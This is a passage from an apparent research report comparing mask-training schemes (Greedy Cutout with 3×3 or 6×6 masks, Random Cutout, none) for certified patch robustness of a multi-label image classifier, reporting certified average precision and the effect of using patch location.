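The network trained on 3×3 masks is certified with a different grid, so this 2025 experiment is a cross-grid test, like those in Saha and colleagues' 2023 tables. Unlike those tables, it also includes a network with no mask training. Measured from that baseline, training on the 3×3 masks gives 105% of the gain in certified average precision that comes from training on matching masks, and Random Cutout gives 88%. These shares change only slightly, to 103% and 86%, when certification uses the patch's location.

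The 105% share is close to the 92% to 103% estimated for single-label images by combining two research groups' results. It doesn't show that the 3×3 masks are better, because the two Greedy Cutout networks differ by only 0.3 points and Jacob and colleagues report no repeated runs. With Random Cutout as the baseline, the share would be 140%, but the matched gain would be only 0.8 points, too small for the ratio to be informative.

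The ranking also depends on the recall a user needs. At 50% certified recall, the matched 6×6 masks gave the highest certified precision, at 51.6%, compared with 51.1% for the 3×3 masks, 47.5% for Random Cutout and 38.5% without mask training. At 75% recall, Random Cutout was best, at 24.6%, compared with 23.5% for the 3×3 masks and 22.7% for the 6×6 masks.

Greedy Cutout's lead over Random Cutout is much smaller than on single-label ImageNet, where it was several points. The greedy search may suit this task less well because it picks the masks that most raise the combined loss over all 80 classes, while certification checks each class separately. The pair of masks that raises the combined loss most may leave a small object uncovered, so training may not include the pairs that prevent that object from being certified.

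Using the patch's location during certification raised certified average precision by 2.9 to 3.1 points for all four networks, whether they had trained on matched masks, mismatched masks or no masks.
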